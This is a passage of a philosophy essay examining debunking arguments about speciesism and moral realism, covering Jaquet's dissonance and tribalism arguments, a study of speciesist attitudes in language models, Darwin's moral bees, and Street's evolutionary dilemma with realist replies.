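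In *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism*, Jaquet names cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs. A smoker who knows that smoking is dangerous can relieve it by giving up cigarettes or by deciding that the evidence is weak. Most meat-eaters, Jaquet argues, believe that it is wrong to harm animals unnecessarily, that farming harms them, and that people do not need to eat so much meat. They can relieve the conflict by becoming vegetarians or by deciding that animals do not matter much. His argument is:

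1. The belief that human interests matter more is explained by people's attempts to reduce cognitive dissonance.
2. Attempts to reduce cognitive dissonance do not track the truth about how much animals matter.
3. Therefore the belief is unjustified.

Jaquet and the philosopher Florian Cova ran three experiments to support the causal premise. They asked meat-eaters how often they ate meat, then gave some of them a text designed to make them uncomfortable. In one experiment, the text was an ethical argument for vegetarianism, while a control group read about the health benefits of eating less meat. Everyone then rated their agreement with nine statements about human priority on a scale from 1 to 6. In all three experiments, the people who had read the uncomfortable text agreed more strongly that humans come first.

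This result is striking because one might expect a description of animal suffering to increase sympathy for animals. It fits other experiments on what psychologists call the meat paradox. *Efforts to overcome vegetarian-induced dissonance among meat eaters* found that people who read about a vegetarian were more inclined to deny that animals have minds than people who read about someone on a gluten-free diet. In two studies with 355 and 251 participants, *Meating of the Minds* found stronger denial among people who were more committed to eating meat or less able to regulate their emotions.

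But Hill and Bertrand (2020), in *Why Do We Believe Humans Matter More than Other Animals?*, point out that the control groups already scored between about 3.6 and 3.8 on this belief, while the groups who read the uncomfortable texts scored between about 3.8 and 4.2. They suggest that people are already speciesists and that dissonance makes them more so.

To support this, Hill and Bertrand imagine a similar experiment on racism before the American Civil War. In it, slave owners who read a moral argument against slavery score 5 out of 6 on racist beliefs, slave owners who read a non-moral argument score 4, and people without slaves score 2. It would be more natural to conclude that guilt about owning slaves had strengthened an existing prejudice that other people shared than that it was the main cause of racism.

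Jaquet replies that his control groups ate meat too, so they already felt dissonance and the experiment only added to it. He attributes the lower scores of his 81 vegetarian participants, around 2, to their lack of dissonance. But people who never thought humans mattered much more are probably more likely to become vegetarians, so their views could be a cause of their diet rather than an effect. Hill and Bertrand add that someone can reject the claim that we should *always* put human interests first and still think we should often do so. Someone who scores 2 may therefore still hold a milder form of speciesism.

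Among the meat-eaters in the three experiments, how often people ate meat was only weakly related to their beliefs. Its correlation with speciesism scores was 0.17, so it accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in those scores. Its correlation with believing that meat is necessary was twice as strong, at 0.35 in the published version of the paper. If people are reducing dissonance, many may do it by telling themselves that they need the protein, without changing their view of the moral standing of pigs.

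Some evidence does favour Jaquet's direction of causation. He cites a study in which people learned how intelligent pigs and tapirs are. The information affected how much they thought tapirs mattered but not how much they thought pigs mattered, although they agreed that intelligence was relevant in general. Few of them are likely to have eaten tapir. If diet simply followed from sincere beliefs about animals, it is hard to see why the same information would change their view of tapirs but not of pigs.

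This study also helps answer an objection to the claim that dissonance is off-track. Discomfort might prompt a meat-eater to think hard about animals and conclude, for good reasons, that they matter less. Jaquet accepts that this belief would not be debunked merely because discomfort started the inquiry. But someone thinking hard and honestly would not ignore a pig's intelligence while taking a tapir's into account.

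The sinking-boat results are a more serious problem for Jaquet. Americans do not generally eat dogs, yet most American adults would save one human over a hundred of them. People favour humans over chimpanzees too. Hill and Bertrand also point out that most people love dogs and refuse to eat them but still rank them below humans. Jaquet could reply that people who need to believe that pigs matter less find it convenient to believe this of all animals, but nobody would need to rank dogs so far below humans to feel better about eating pigs. The evidence suggests that dissonance strengthens the belief that animals matter less, especially about farmed animals, but does not show that dissonance produces it.

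Jaquet's fallback is that even if dissonance only strengthens belief in human priority, people hold that belief more confidently than they should. That seems right, but it is a much weaker conclusion, since almost every belief is subject to some distorting influence, as Hill and Bertrand observe. To show that the belief itself is unjustified, Jaquet has to explain what else causes it and why that source is bad too.

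### Jaquet's argument from tribalism

The second source he proposes is tribalism, the tendency to favour members of one's own group over outsiders. In *Speciesism and Tribalism*, Jaquet argues as follows:

1. Tribalism largely shapes the belief that human interests matter more.
2. Tribalism is an unreliable source of moral beliefs, because it evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth and because it produces many false moral beliefs, such as racist ones.
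3. Therefore the belief is unjustified to the extent that it comes from tribalism.

Michael Billig and Henri Tajfel openly divided participants into two groups at random and asked them to share out money anonymously. Participants favoured their own group, and even accepted less money for it when this put it further ahead of the other. Jaquet thinks we treat humans as another such group, and an unusually conspicuous one, since almost everyone can easily tell who belongs.

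Jaquet cites six studies by Tendayi Viki and colleagues to show that people associate outsiders with animals. In one, British participants matched English and French names with words such as "person", "citizen", "pet" and "wild", and they linked the French names with the animal words more often. The correlation between speciesism and other prejudices also fits his hypothesis, because a common tendency to favour insiders would explain it. *Humans first* found that many people expect every species to favour its own, which fits the hypothesis too.

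All of this evidence is indirect. Jaquet and Cova made people feel more dissonance and measured the effect, but Jaquet's evidence for tribalism is mostly that attitudes to animals resemble attitudes to human outsiders. The resemblance is real, but similar attitudes can have different causes. A better test would vary how strongly people feel they belong to the human group and measure whether this changes how much weight they give to a pig's pain.

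Tribalism also makes it hard to explain why many five-year-olds choose to save dogs over humans. Jaquet stresses that favouring one's own group appears very early. Infants prefer members of their own group, and white American three-year-olds and Taiwanese toddlers preferred faces like their own. He adds that young children already distinguish sharply between humans and animals. If these two tendencies were enough to explain why adults put humans first, five-year-olds should do so almost as firmly.

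Jaquet could reply that small children count the family dog as one of their group and only later learn that it does not belong. But then tribalism cannot explain the belief by itself, because children must also learn to treat animals as outsiders, and we would need to know how they learn this. They might learn it from seeing animals in farms and shops, which may have little to do with how much animals matter. Or they might learn it by discovering that humans can do things that dogs cannot, which some philosophers would consider relevant.

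### Loyalty to family

Most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. If tribalism discredits loyalty to one's species, it might seem to discredit this belief too. Jaquet replies that tribalism evolved to help large groups of strangers cooperate, whereas love for relatives comes from kin altruism, the tendency to help those who share one's genes, and loyalty to friends comes from exchanging favours. He adds that we should not assume beliefs about family duties are justified, because kin altruism and the exchange of favours also evolved.

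Each answer supports a different version of his argument. If tribalism is unreliable because it has produced so many false beliefs, its failings need not count against kin altruism, which is a different mechanism. But if tribalism is unreliable because it evolved, the same doubt applies to kin altruism, since natural selection favoured parents who cared for their children whether or not they had a duty to do so. Anyone who uses the evolutionary version must therefore doubt Jim's duty to Jill or find other support for it. Taken further, this version casts doubt on moral beliefs in general, including the belief that speciesism is wrong.

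Family loyalty may have other support. In his 2023 paper, Jaquet suggests that parents have special duties to their children because they have a personal relationship, which would suffer if parents treated their children as strangers. He thinks that belonging to the same species is not a relationship of this kind. If the farmer started to give Pete's interests equal weight, he and Hugh would remain members of the same species and could remain good neighbours. If Jaquet is right, family loyalty can survive the debunking of the intuition behind it because people have an independent reason for it, but defenders of species loyalty would still have to find one.

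They might also question the claim that tribalism has a bad record. Jaquet judges it mainly by racism, which is certainly bad. But group loyalty also leads people to think they should help their neighbours after a flood, and many of us would call that belief true. A defender of the milder relative view could say that group loyalty is a fair guide to whom we should help, but a terrible one for deciding whom we may harm. This would weaken the argument against rescuing humans first, but it would do little to justify experiments on pigs.

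### If mental capacity explains the belief

Jaquet thinks that dissonance and tribalism together are enough to undermine the belief that humans matter more. He suggests subtracting each source's contribution from people's confidence in that belief. If someone is 90 per cent confident, and dissonance accounts for 15 points of this and tribalism for 30, only 45 per cent would remain and the person should no longer hold the belief. If the contributions were 10 and 20 points, 60 per cent would remain and the person could keep it. I invented both sets of numbers, and the experiments do not supply real ones, because a rise of a few tenths on an agreement scale cannot be converted into a share of anyone's confidence.

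People give some weight to mental capacity, and neither of Jaquet's arguments shows that this is a mistake. If the farmer prefers Hugh because Hugh is rational, tracing other people's preferences to tribalism does not undermine his reason. The part of the belief that rests on capacity could therefore still be justified, but it would support personism, not speciesism. Most participants in *Humans first* put a severely impaired human ahead of an equally capable chimpanzee, which personism would not support.

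Cognitive dissonance can also bias beliefs about animals' mental capacities. Jaquet describes an experiment in which people looked at a picture of a cow or a lamb. Those who read that the animal was going to be slaughtered for meat thought it had a less developed mind than did those who read that it would be moved to another field. So a meat-eater who says "pigs matter less because they understand less" may have a relevant reason but a biased estimate of what pigs understand, which learning more about pigs could correct.

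Even if Jaquet's argument fully succeeded, it would not prove that animals matter equally, since a debunked belief may still be true. He reaches that conclusion by relying on a rival intuition, that merely biological differences are morally irrelevant. That intuition also has causes, and a fair inquiry would have to examine them.

### The same questions for language models

Every participant so far has been human, and so belongs to one of the species being compared. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) put similar questions to large language models. These are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn to produce text from vast amounts of human writing.

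Their first study used SpeciesismBench, a set of 1,003 statements in which a speaker casually approves of a use of animals, such as a new pigskin jacket or a pheasant shoot. A language model wrote the statements and human reviewers checked them. The researchers asked 17 models from six families whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models called 86 per cent of the statements speciesist but only 34 per cent morally wrong. Llama 3.3 70B called the most statements wrong, at about 53 per cent. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4 called 30, 19 and 21 per cent wrong, respectively.

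The models condemned fur in 49 per cent of cases and meat in 28 per cent, which is roughly how Western opinion divides. The recognition score is less informative because every statement in the set counts as speciesist, so a model that always answered "speciesist" would score 100 per cent.

The second study gave seven models the tests that psychologists had used on people, asking each question 50 times:

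| Test | Human participants | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Speciesism Scale (1 to 7) | average about 3.6 | from 1.8 (DeepSeek-R1) to 3.3 (Llama 4 Maverick) |
| Sinking boats | most adults save one human over 100 animals; many children do not | nearly always save one human, even over 100 animals |
| Human and chimpanzee of equal capacity | favour the human | no preference, in all seven models |
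| Chimpanzee of higher capacity | favour the human | five favour the chimpanzee; two have no preference |

The models thus appeared less speciesist than people on the scale but more speciesist in the boat questions. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models give weight to mental capacity rather than species. The researchers did not mention capacity in the boat questions, so the models may have assumed that a human had much more of it than a dog. They did state the capacities when the choice was between a human and a chimpanzee. But drawing attention to capacity may itself have led the models to use it, and the researchers do not know whether the models would have responded the same way to a plainly irrelevant feature.

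Their third study makes the capacity explanation harder to accept. They asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating animals. The models continued phrases about pigs, cows or chickens in a neutral or approving way 59.4 per cent of the time on average, although Gemini 1.5 Pro objected to most of these prompts. The models refused 95 per cent of the time when the animals were cats, dogs or dolphins. The models rationalised violence in 19.4 per cent of their answers about farmed animals and 0.6 per cent of their answers about the other animals.

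Wilks and colleagues chose dogs and pigs for their boats partly because they are similar in intelligence. A model that weighed animals only by mental capacity should not treat them so differently. Companies also train their models to refuse some requests, and a rule against helping with cruelty to pets could produce the same difference without any judgement about how much a dog matters. The models in all three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may answer differently. The results give little basis for predicting how, because more capable models did not consistently condemn speciesism either more or less.

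If a language model gave the same answer as us about Hugh and Pete, that would be weaker evidence that our values are objective than if the visitor from another planet did. The visitor formed its values without us, but language models learn from human writing, and companies then adjust them to suit human preferences. If a model saves one human over a hundred dogs, it may simply be repeating the answer people have given before.

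A model's disagreements with most people are not independent of human views either. Philosophers have argued in print for decades that an equally capable chimpanzee should count as much as a human, and a model can learn that answer from them. Jotautaitė and colleagues also assume that the psychological tests were in the training data, so the models may have learned which answers looked ethical.

These answers also do not show what a model would accept on reflection. The researchers collected immediate responses to separate questions and did not ask the models to reconcile their refusal to discuss eating dogs with their readiness to discuss eating pigs. An agent in reflective equilibrium would have to give up one of those responses or find a difference between dogs and pigs that justified both. Evidence for moral convergence would have to come from agents that started with different values,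 worked through such conflicts and arrived at the same view.

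## Darwin's moral bees and the evolutionary challenge to moral truth

Nobody has yet met intelligent agents who started with values unlike ours and then reasoned about them. Charles Darwin imagined some in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He claimed that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

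In real hives, worker bees are sisters, and before winter they kill or drive out the males, known as drones. Queens kill young queens who could replace them. Darwin thought natural selection had produced the hatred behind this behaviour because it benefited the community. He expected that a bee as intelligent as a human would have a conscience that approved of the killing.

### How a bee could have a conscience

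Darwin held that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as ours. He thought this would happen in four steps:

1. Social instincts lead the animal to enjoy the company of its fellows, sympathise with them and help them. These feelings extend only to its own group, not to its whole species.
2. As its mind develops, the animal keeps remembering what it has done. Hunger is strong but soon passes and is hard to recall vividly, while the social instincts are always there. An animal that neglected its companions in order to eat will therefore feel dissatisfied afterwards.
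3. Once the animals have language, they can tell one another how each should act for the common good. Sympathy makes each of them care about the others' praise and blame.
4. Habit strengthens the social instincts, and with them obedience to the community's wishes.

Darwin gave an everyday example of the second step in a letter to his cousin Hensleigh Wedgwood, quoted in the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Moral Nature*. A good pointer, a dog bred to stand still and point at game, might give in to temptation and rush at a hare. Darwin thought the dog would be dissatisfied with itself and regret what it had done.

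An intelligent worker bee might likewise spare a brother she has grown fond of. By midwinter her fondness has faded, the honey is running low, and she remembers that she put one drone before the hive. She would feel guilty for not killing him, much as we might feel guilty for letting down a friend. Darwin's four steps explain why she has a conscience, but what she feels guilty about depends on the instincts she started with.

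Lillehammer (2010) points out in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man* that Darwin does not distinguish between giving people surroundings like those of bees and changing the people themselves. Ordinary humans in a hive might kill their brothers only because the food would otherwise run out, and might hate doing it. That would not trouble a moral realist, who can accept that desperate circumstances make different actions right. The challenge to realism comes from people who have also inherited the bees' instincts and would see the killing as a duty, while we would see it as a crime or a last resort.

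### Cobbe, Sidgwick and Abbot

Frances Power Cobbe, a religious writer and social reformer, had recommended Kant's ethics to Darwin before his book came out. When she read his account of morality, she predicted that its general acceptance would sound "the knell of the virtue of mankind". She argued, in a passage Lillehammer quotes, that if Darwin was right, the moral sense corresponded to nothing lasting or universal. It was only "the provincial prejudice" of one little world, and better-informed people on Mars would smile at it.

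In his second edition (1874), Darwin took Cobbe to mean that the bees' morality would reverse social duty by harming individuals. He replied that bees had acquired their instincts for the good of the community, which she had overlooked. He also hoped that few people believed in virtue on such weak grounds.

This answers only part of her charge. The killings may be good for the hive, but that makes them right only if the good of the community determines what is right. Darwin believed something like this. He defined the general good as rearing the greatest number of individuals in full health and vigour, with all their faculties perfect, under the conditions they lived in. But Cobbe could have asked why her Martians should accept this standard, since Darwin's approval of it might also be a product of a social animal's instincts.

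Reviewing Cobbe in 1872, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick felt sure that "a superior bee" would "aspire to a milder solution of the population question". Darwin doubted it, because many human societies had controlled their numbers by killing infant girls. Lillehammer thinks this reply made things harder for Darwin, because his standard would commit him to approving of infanticide if it had served those communities, and he did nothing to show that it had not.

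Darwin and Sidgwick disagreed about how far reflection can change the aims that instinct gives us. Sidgwick's superior bee can use her intelligence to question her instincts. She might notice that drones suffer and look for another way to save honey. Darwin's bee uses her intelligence to remember what she has done, compare her impulses and understand what the hive expects of her, but her aims still come from instinct.

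The disagreement was only partial, because Darwin thought that human sympathy, which instinct first confined to the group, might eventually extend to all sentient beings. But reflection could only extend a sympathy that was already there. If workers feel nothing for drones, it is unclear why a superior bee would look for a milder solution. Sidgwick answered that reason itself gives us no ground for preferring our own happiness to anyone else's.

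The American minister Francis Ellingwood Abbot went further than Sidgwick. In an 1874 essay described by the historian Greg Priest, Abbot argued that all moral beings would arrive at the same principles, because rights and duties are "objective and universal facts". He sent the essay to Darwin, who replied that social animals have instinctive obligations, such as a mother's to protect her offspring, and that these differ somewhat between species. Darwin could not see why these obligations should become universal when one of those species began to judge its own conduct.

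Darwin's sons later asked the philosopher William James what their father had meant. James thought Darwin was denying that any single standard could measure the virtue of both the rabbit and the lion, and he considered Darwin's view sounder than Abbot's.

Darwin may well have been right to expect different species to disagree about morality, but this alone does not show that none of them is right. Abbot could have said that the bees were making a moral mistake, just as a species with poor eyesight would misjudge distances. To rule that out, Darwin would have needed an argument about how moral truths, if there are any, could have affected what evolved.

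### From the hive to Andromeda

In the essay *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?*, the philosopher Michael Ruse considered whether human moral convictions hold in another galaxy. The belief that rape is wrong is a good test because few human convictions are firmer. Whether it holds on Andromeda depends on what the Andromedans are like.

If Andromedans reproduce by releasing pollen, as some plants do, and don't care whose pollen reaches them, then nothing on Andromeda has the features that make rape wrong on Earth, and a realist can accept that no wrong occurs there. But suppose forced mating terrifies and injures Andromedans just as it would humans, yet all of them, including the victims, think it permissible. A realist who thinks rape is wrong because of what it does to the victim must then say that the whole species is mistaken.

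Ruse (2020), in *Building blocks of morality*, rejects the idea that objective facts could show such a species to be wrong. He compares moral claims to expressions of emotion, such as saying one hates spinach. He starts from Darwin's bees and argues that, because evolution has no direction, we could have evolved to hold quite different norms. If morality were objective, it would be the same however we had evolved, so we might be completely deceived about it all our lives. For all we know, true morality might require sisters to kill their brothers. Ruse thinks this is absurd, because an objective morality ought to be readily accessible to everyone, like the fact that two and two make four.

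He makes the same point with humans who have our nature but a different culture, and names their morality after John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State for much of the 1950s. These people believe they ought to hate their neighbours, but they realise their neighbours feel the same way, so they negotiate and get along. They could live like this indefinitely without finding out that they ought to love their neighbours.

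Ruse asks too much of objective truth, since not even all mathematical truths are easy to know. Everyone can add two and two, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and most people still cannot follow the proof. A realist can therefore accept that evolution might have given us false moral beliefs. It would be more worrying to learn that it probably has, or that only extraordinary luck could have prevented it.

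### Street's evolutionary premise

Street argues that realists face this problem. Her premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value. Creatures that saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. In every culture, people tend to think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. They could have believed the opposite, for instance that a kindness is a reason to harm whoever did it, but we don't find such values.

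Street thinks that natural selection shaped tendencies more basic than moral beliefs, such as the pull a bird may feel to feed its chicks or a chimpanzee's sense that help calls for help in return. Humans later became able to put such tendencies into words and question them. Culture and reflection have changed our values a great deal since then, and people can decide to resist an instinct. Her argument requires only that if our basic tendencies had been very different, our considered values would have been different too, in roughly corresponding ways.

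She gives three examples:

- If we had evolved more like lions, males would often have felt that circumstances called for killing offspring that were not their own. The mothers would not have held it against them and would soon have accepted them as mates.
- If we had evolved more like bonobos, we would have felt that all kinds of situations called for sex with all kinds of partners.
- If we had evolved more like the social insects, we would have been devoted to the whole community and seen our own survival as good only so far as it was useful to others.

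Darwin's bees belong with the third example. Street admits that her evolutionary account is partly speculative, but the premise does not depend on the details, since a species that evolved to eat its rivals' young would probably not share our views about childcare.

The premise also applies to the farmer's preference for Hugh. Street says evolution helps to explain the belief that killing a human is much more serious than killing another animal. But evolution also helps to explain why we think pain is bad, a belief Singer relies on. Street's argument therefore favors neither side of the debate about speciesism. Realists on both sides would have to explain how they could know that their view was true.

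### If evolution had nothing to do with moral truth

Street asks whether the independent truths that realists believe in had any relation to the pressures that shaped our values. The realist must answer yes or no, and she argues that both answers fail.

If evolution's influence on our values had no relation to the moral truth, Street says, relying on it would be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. So many values are possible that it would be an astonishing coincidence if the ones that helped our ancestors to reproduce were also the correct ones. Without that coincidence, most of our beliefs about value are probably false. Few realists would accept this, since they usually think we know that cruelty is wrong.

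A realist might answer that people have reflected on their values for thousands of years and corrected many of them. Street agrees that reflection has had a large influence, but she denies that anyone can reflect on values from outside them. To test one value judgement, we have to rely on others, at least while we test it. If evolution has distorted all of them, we are using distorted judgements to assess other distorted judgements.

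So Sidgwick's superior bee cannot settle the matter by thinking harder. She may ask whether killing her brother is fair, but her idea of fairness is also a product of life in the hive.

### If evolution tracked moral truth

The realist can instead say that evolution led us towards the truth, which Street calls the tracking account. On this account, our ancestors benefited from recognising what they really had reason to do, so natural selection favoured those who were good at it. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested to her that the ability to respond to reasons might have evolved much as speed did in cheetahs and long necks in giraffes.

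Street points out that this is a scientific hypothesis and has to compete with others. She prefers the adaptive link account, on which value judgements helped our ancestors by linking their circumstances to useful responses. The reflex that pulls a hand back from a hot surface makes this kind of link without any judgement. The judgement that we should help those who have helped us works more flexibly, but it also prompts a response that tended to help our ancestors reproduce, whether or not the judgement was true.

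The two accounts explain the same facts differently:

| Fact to explain | Tracking account | Adaptive link account |
|---|---|---|
| Most people think they should care for their children | It is true, and seeing that it was true helped our ancestors reproduce | Ancestors who thought so looked after their children and left more descendants |
| People tend to favour their own group over outsiders | No good explanation, if the tendency is a mistake | It directed help to relatives and to those likely to return it |
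| Nobody thinks an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it | Such a belief would be false | Such a belief would have been useless or harmful |

Street argues that the adaptive link account is simpler, because it needs no independent moral truths. It is also clearer. An ancestor who failed to notice a fire could be burned, but it is hard to see how failing to notice an independent moral truth would have hurt them unless it changed what they did. The adaptive link account also explains more, because it accounts in the same way for the values we keep, the prejudices we reject and the strange values that nobody has.

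The same argument does not undermine our beliefs about predators, because we can't explain why it was useful to believe that a lion was nearby without mentioning lions. But we can explain why it was useful to believe that we should feed our children just by noting that fed children survive, without assuming that the belief is true.

Naturalists could reply that moral facts are natural facts, and that humans evolved to detect many natural facts. Street asks how they know which natural facts are the moral ones. Humans might identify goodness with the well-being of individuals, while intelligent bees might identify it with the strength of the hive. Each species could be very good at detecting the property it had chosen. To decide which choice was right, a naturalist would have to rely on judgements that evolution had shaped, so Street's dilemma still applies.

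Moral knowledge might also be a by-product of something else that evolved. Our ancestors didn't need astrophysics, yet humans can do it because they can observe, measure and reason. Street replies that astrophysics extends more basic abilities to learn about the physical world, which evolution can explain. A realist would have to identify a similar basic ability to detect moral truths. Without one, it would be an enormous fluke for humans to have such a specialised capacity, like a fully formed eye appearing as a side effect of something unrelated.

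### Can moral reasoning stand on its own?

A realist could argue that moral knowledge needs only ordinary reasoning, not a specialised capacity, and that the evolutionary history of reasoning matters no more to ethics than to geometry. Sidgwick (1876) defended an early version of this view in *The Theory of Evolution in Its Application to Practice*. He argued that all moral principles, true or false, must have developed from something simpler, so we cannot tell which are true from the mere fact that they developed. He added that if we distrusted every faculty that had evolved, we could trust none, including those that led us to believe in evolution. Higher mathematics appeared long after the moral sense, and nobody doubts it for appearing later.

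This is a good reply to Cobbe, who thought the humble origin of the moral sense was enough to discredit it. But Street asks whether the truth of our beliefs had anything to do with why we hold them, and she does not distrust beliefs merely because they evolved. Basic arithmetic does well on this test, because an ancestor who saw four children leave the camp and three return needed to know that one was missing. Mathematicians could then build on such beliefs by careful proof.

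Defenders of moral reasoning can point out that people have corrected their moral beliefs too. Many have rejected the tendency to care less about outsiders, even though evolution probably encouraged it. Street can explain this without moral realism, because people may reject one evolved attitude when it conflicts with others they hold. Reasoning can lead us from true premises to true conclusions, but we need at least one true moral premise to start from. For example, a bee who believes that whatever weakens the hive should die could reason validly that she should kill a brother who weakens it.

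Anyone who relies on the independence of moral reasoning must therefore assume that some of our starting points are sound. Some philosophers choose impartial benevolence, because natural selection is unlikely to have favoured people who cared as much about strangers as about their own children. If they are right, that principle might escape the dilemma, but it would still need support, because a belief that doesn't help anyone reproduce can also be false.

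Sidgwick's comparison with other faculties raises a further difficulty for Street. Scientific reasoning depends on beliefs about what we have reason to believe, such as that fossils support evolution, and these beliefs also evolved. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a set of Harvard course notes, describes a common response to her argument. If the argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, and many philosophers think it absurd that what counts as evidence depends on our attitudes.

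Street has since accepted this conclusion and argued that reasons for belief depend on our attitudes too. This is consistent, but it makes her position harder to accept. A critic who was willing to give up independent moral truths may still deny that the fossils support evolution only because of what we value. If that claim about the fossils is false, the general argument must contain a mistake, even if the critic cannot yet identify it.

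### Third-factor replies

Other realists accept the adaptive link account but deny that it makes the truth of our moral beliefs a matter of luck. They look for a third factor that explains both why we have certain values and why those values are correct. The philosopher David Enoch, for example, assumes that survival is good. Natural selection favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors survive. If survival is good, those attitudes helped them achieve something good, without anyone having to detect its goodness.

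Street argued that realists who claim a relation between evolution and moral truth must say that evolution tracked the truth. A third-factor account gives them another option. The Harvard notes raise a related objection, that she considers only causal explanations of how our beliefs match the truth. Our wish to survive may have a causal explanation, while the goodness of survival makes that wish correct without causing anything.

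Enoch's explanation works only if survival really is good. An intelligent bee could argue the same way from the premise that a strong hive is good. She could say that evolution gave bees attitudes that strengthen the hive, so those attitudes tend to be correct, including her belief that she should kill her brother. A human who thinks she is wrong needs to reject her premise for a reason she could not equally use against ours.

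Realists can fairly reply that no belief-forming faculty can be checked from the outside. We use our eyes to test our eyesight, and Street assumes that there were predators when she explains why our ancestors could detect them. But eyesight can fail these tests. People learned that mirages were illusions by walking towards them and finding no water. The third-factor test is much easier to pass, since any species whose values helped it reproduce could pass it by assuming that its deepest evolved value was correct. The third-factor reply shows that someone who already believes survival is good can consistently believe in both evolution and moral truth, but it gives someone who doubts that survival is good no reason to believe it.

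### Skarsaune on pleasure and pain

In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune tries to answer Street without relying on such a contestable assumption. He considers the claim that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, at least for whoever feels them, and argues that realists can meet Street's challenge whether or not that claim is true.

Evolution led our ancestors to enjoy food, sex, the welfare of their children and standing in their group, because those who enjoyed such things pursued them and left more descendants. People came to value what they enjoyed. If pleasure is usually good, then by making an activity pleasant, evolution usually made it good and also led people to value it, without having to track which activities were already good. Skarsaune, borrowing a phrase from Enoch, calls this a pre-established harmony.

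If the claim is false, we are wrong to think that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin, that an anaesthetic improves root-canal surgery, or that army cooks have reason to make the food tasty. A large part of our moral outlook would be false, because so many of our values depend on pleasure and pain. The realist would then have to accept the sceptical conclusion that Street thought far-fetched, but that conclusion would be correct.

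Street had anticipated an appeal to pain and answered it with a second dilemma. If a sensation can count as pain even when we do not mind it, pain need not be bad. A patient might take a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation from his broken leg, and it would be odd to insist that the sensation itself still gave him a reason to stop it. But if a sensation counts as pain only when we mind it, its badness depends on our attitude to it, whereas realism requires it to be independent of our attitudes.

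Skarsaune replies that Street conflates several states of mind. Disliking a sensation, or wanting it to stop, is different from believing that it is bad or that one has a reason to stop it. A mouse can dislike being burned without having any beliefs about reasons. Realists such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel accept that dislike or aversion is part of what makes something a pain. They claim only that pain's badness does not depend on anyone judging it to be bad. Skarsaune's reply seems right, and it means that Street's second dilemma succeeds only against a kind of realism that few people hold.

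It is less clear that his main argument succeeds. He considers both the possibility that pain is bad and the possibility that it is not, so he does not assume that it is bad. But he also gives us no reason to think that it is. The bee could copy this argument too. If serving the hive is usually good, evolution has led bees to value what is good, and if it is not, most of what bees believe about morality is false. Even if both statements are true, she still would not know whether to kill her brother.

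Skarsaune has a better starting point than the bee. Only a creature with a hive is likely to think that hives matter most, whereas a human, an Andromedan and a drone could all agree that their own pain was bad for them. Someone with a bad burn usually needs no theory to be convinced that their pain is bad. Street can reply that evolution would have convinced them of this whether or not it was true, but it is harder to imagine that they are wrong than that the bee is.

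Even if Skarsaune is right, realists still have to explain our other values. He thinks evolution has less influence on beliefs that are not tied to pleasure and pain. Christian ethics, for instance, rejects the evolved tendency to retaliate, and most people he knows reject the tendency to give outsiders a lower moral status. But some evolved convictions have survived much reflection, including the belief that we owe more to our own children than to strangers.

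His starting point also leaves open whether the farmer has any reason to care about Hugh or Pete, and whether he should care about them equally. It implies only that Pete's mud bath is good for Pete and Hugh's Chopin is good for Hugh. Singer would need a further premise about impartiality, and someone who believes in human priority would need one about species. Either premise could face Street's dilemma again.

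### What would be true for the bee

Street avoids the dilemma by rejecting independent moral truths. Realists think some things are valuable and that evolution may have led us to notice them. Street writes, "Before life began, nothing was valuable." She thinks evolution, along with many other causes, led creatures to value things, and that truths about value depend on those attitudes.

In her later work she defends Humean constructivism, which starts from each agent's own values. On this view, the truth is what our own values commit us to once we have examined them thoroughly, so any match between human values and the truth is not a coincidence. People can still be mistaken. For example, a man who believes that outsiders deserve worse treatment would be wrong if his belief could not survive such an examination.

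On Street's view, if the belief of Darwin's bee that she should kill her brother would survive full reflection, then it is true for her. It might be false if she also cared about drones, or came to see that a milder policy would serve the hive just as well. Whether a superior bee would spare the drones therefore depends on what she values, and intelligence alone cannot guarantee it. Darwin was right that her instincts matter, but Sidgwick might have been right about a particular bee with enough sympathy for her brothers. Kantian constructivists disagree with Street because they think that being an agent at all commits the bee to certain values.

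We could oppose the killings without thinking the bee had made an error. If our values commit us to protecting the drones, we have reason to stop her, and the drones have their own reasons to resist. But we could not honestly tell the bee that she was overlooking a reason to stop unless something she already valued gave her one.

Similarly, Cobbe's Martians might smile at our devotion to our children, but they could not call it a mistake merely because they did not share it. In this sense, human values can be true for humans even if no other intelligent species would accept them. These values come from a particular history, as Cobbe feared, but they would be a prejudice only if they rested on false beliefs or conflicted with our deeper values.

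Street's view concerns each agent's values, not those of a species. Two farmers might reflect equally carefully, yet one might decide that Hugh's interests matter more than Pete's and the other that they matter equally. On Street's view, both could be right about their own reasons.

A critic might ask whether evolution has undermined Street's theory as well. She replies by imagining an alien investigator whose values are entirely different from ours. The alien could consider the same arguments, including the dilemma, and conclude that moral truths depend on attitudes. If so, her theory does not rest on human moral beliefs, and intelligent species could agree about what makes a value true without agreeing about what is valuable. But the alien would have to share our standards of evidence. Street grants that this complicates her reply, since she thinks the dilemma applies to those standards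 too.

Many people will find the consequences of Street's view harder to accept than its theory of evidence. Suppose humans had evolved like lions, and men who killed their stepchildren still approved of it after full reflection. She would have to say they had made no mistake about their reasons. In later work, she accepts that a perfectly coherent agent could have appalling aims. A realist can say that these men would be wrong whatever they thought, but must explain how we could know we are not making a similar mistake.

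## Sidgwick's point of view of the universe

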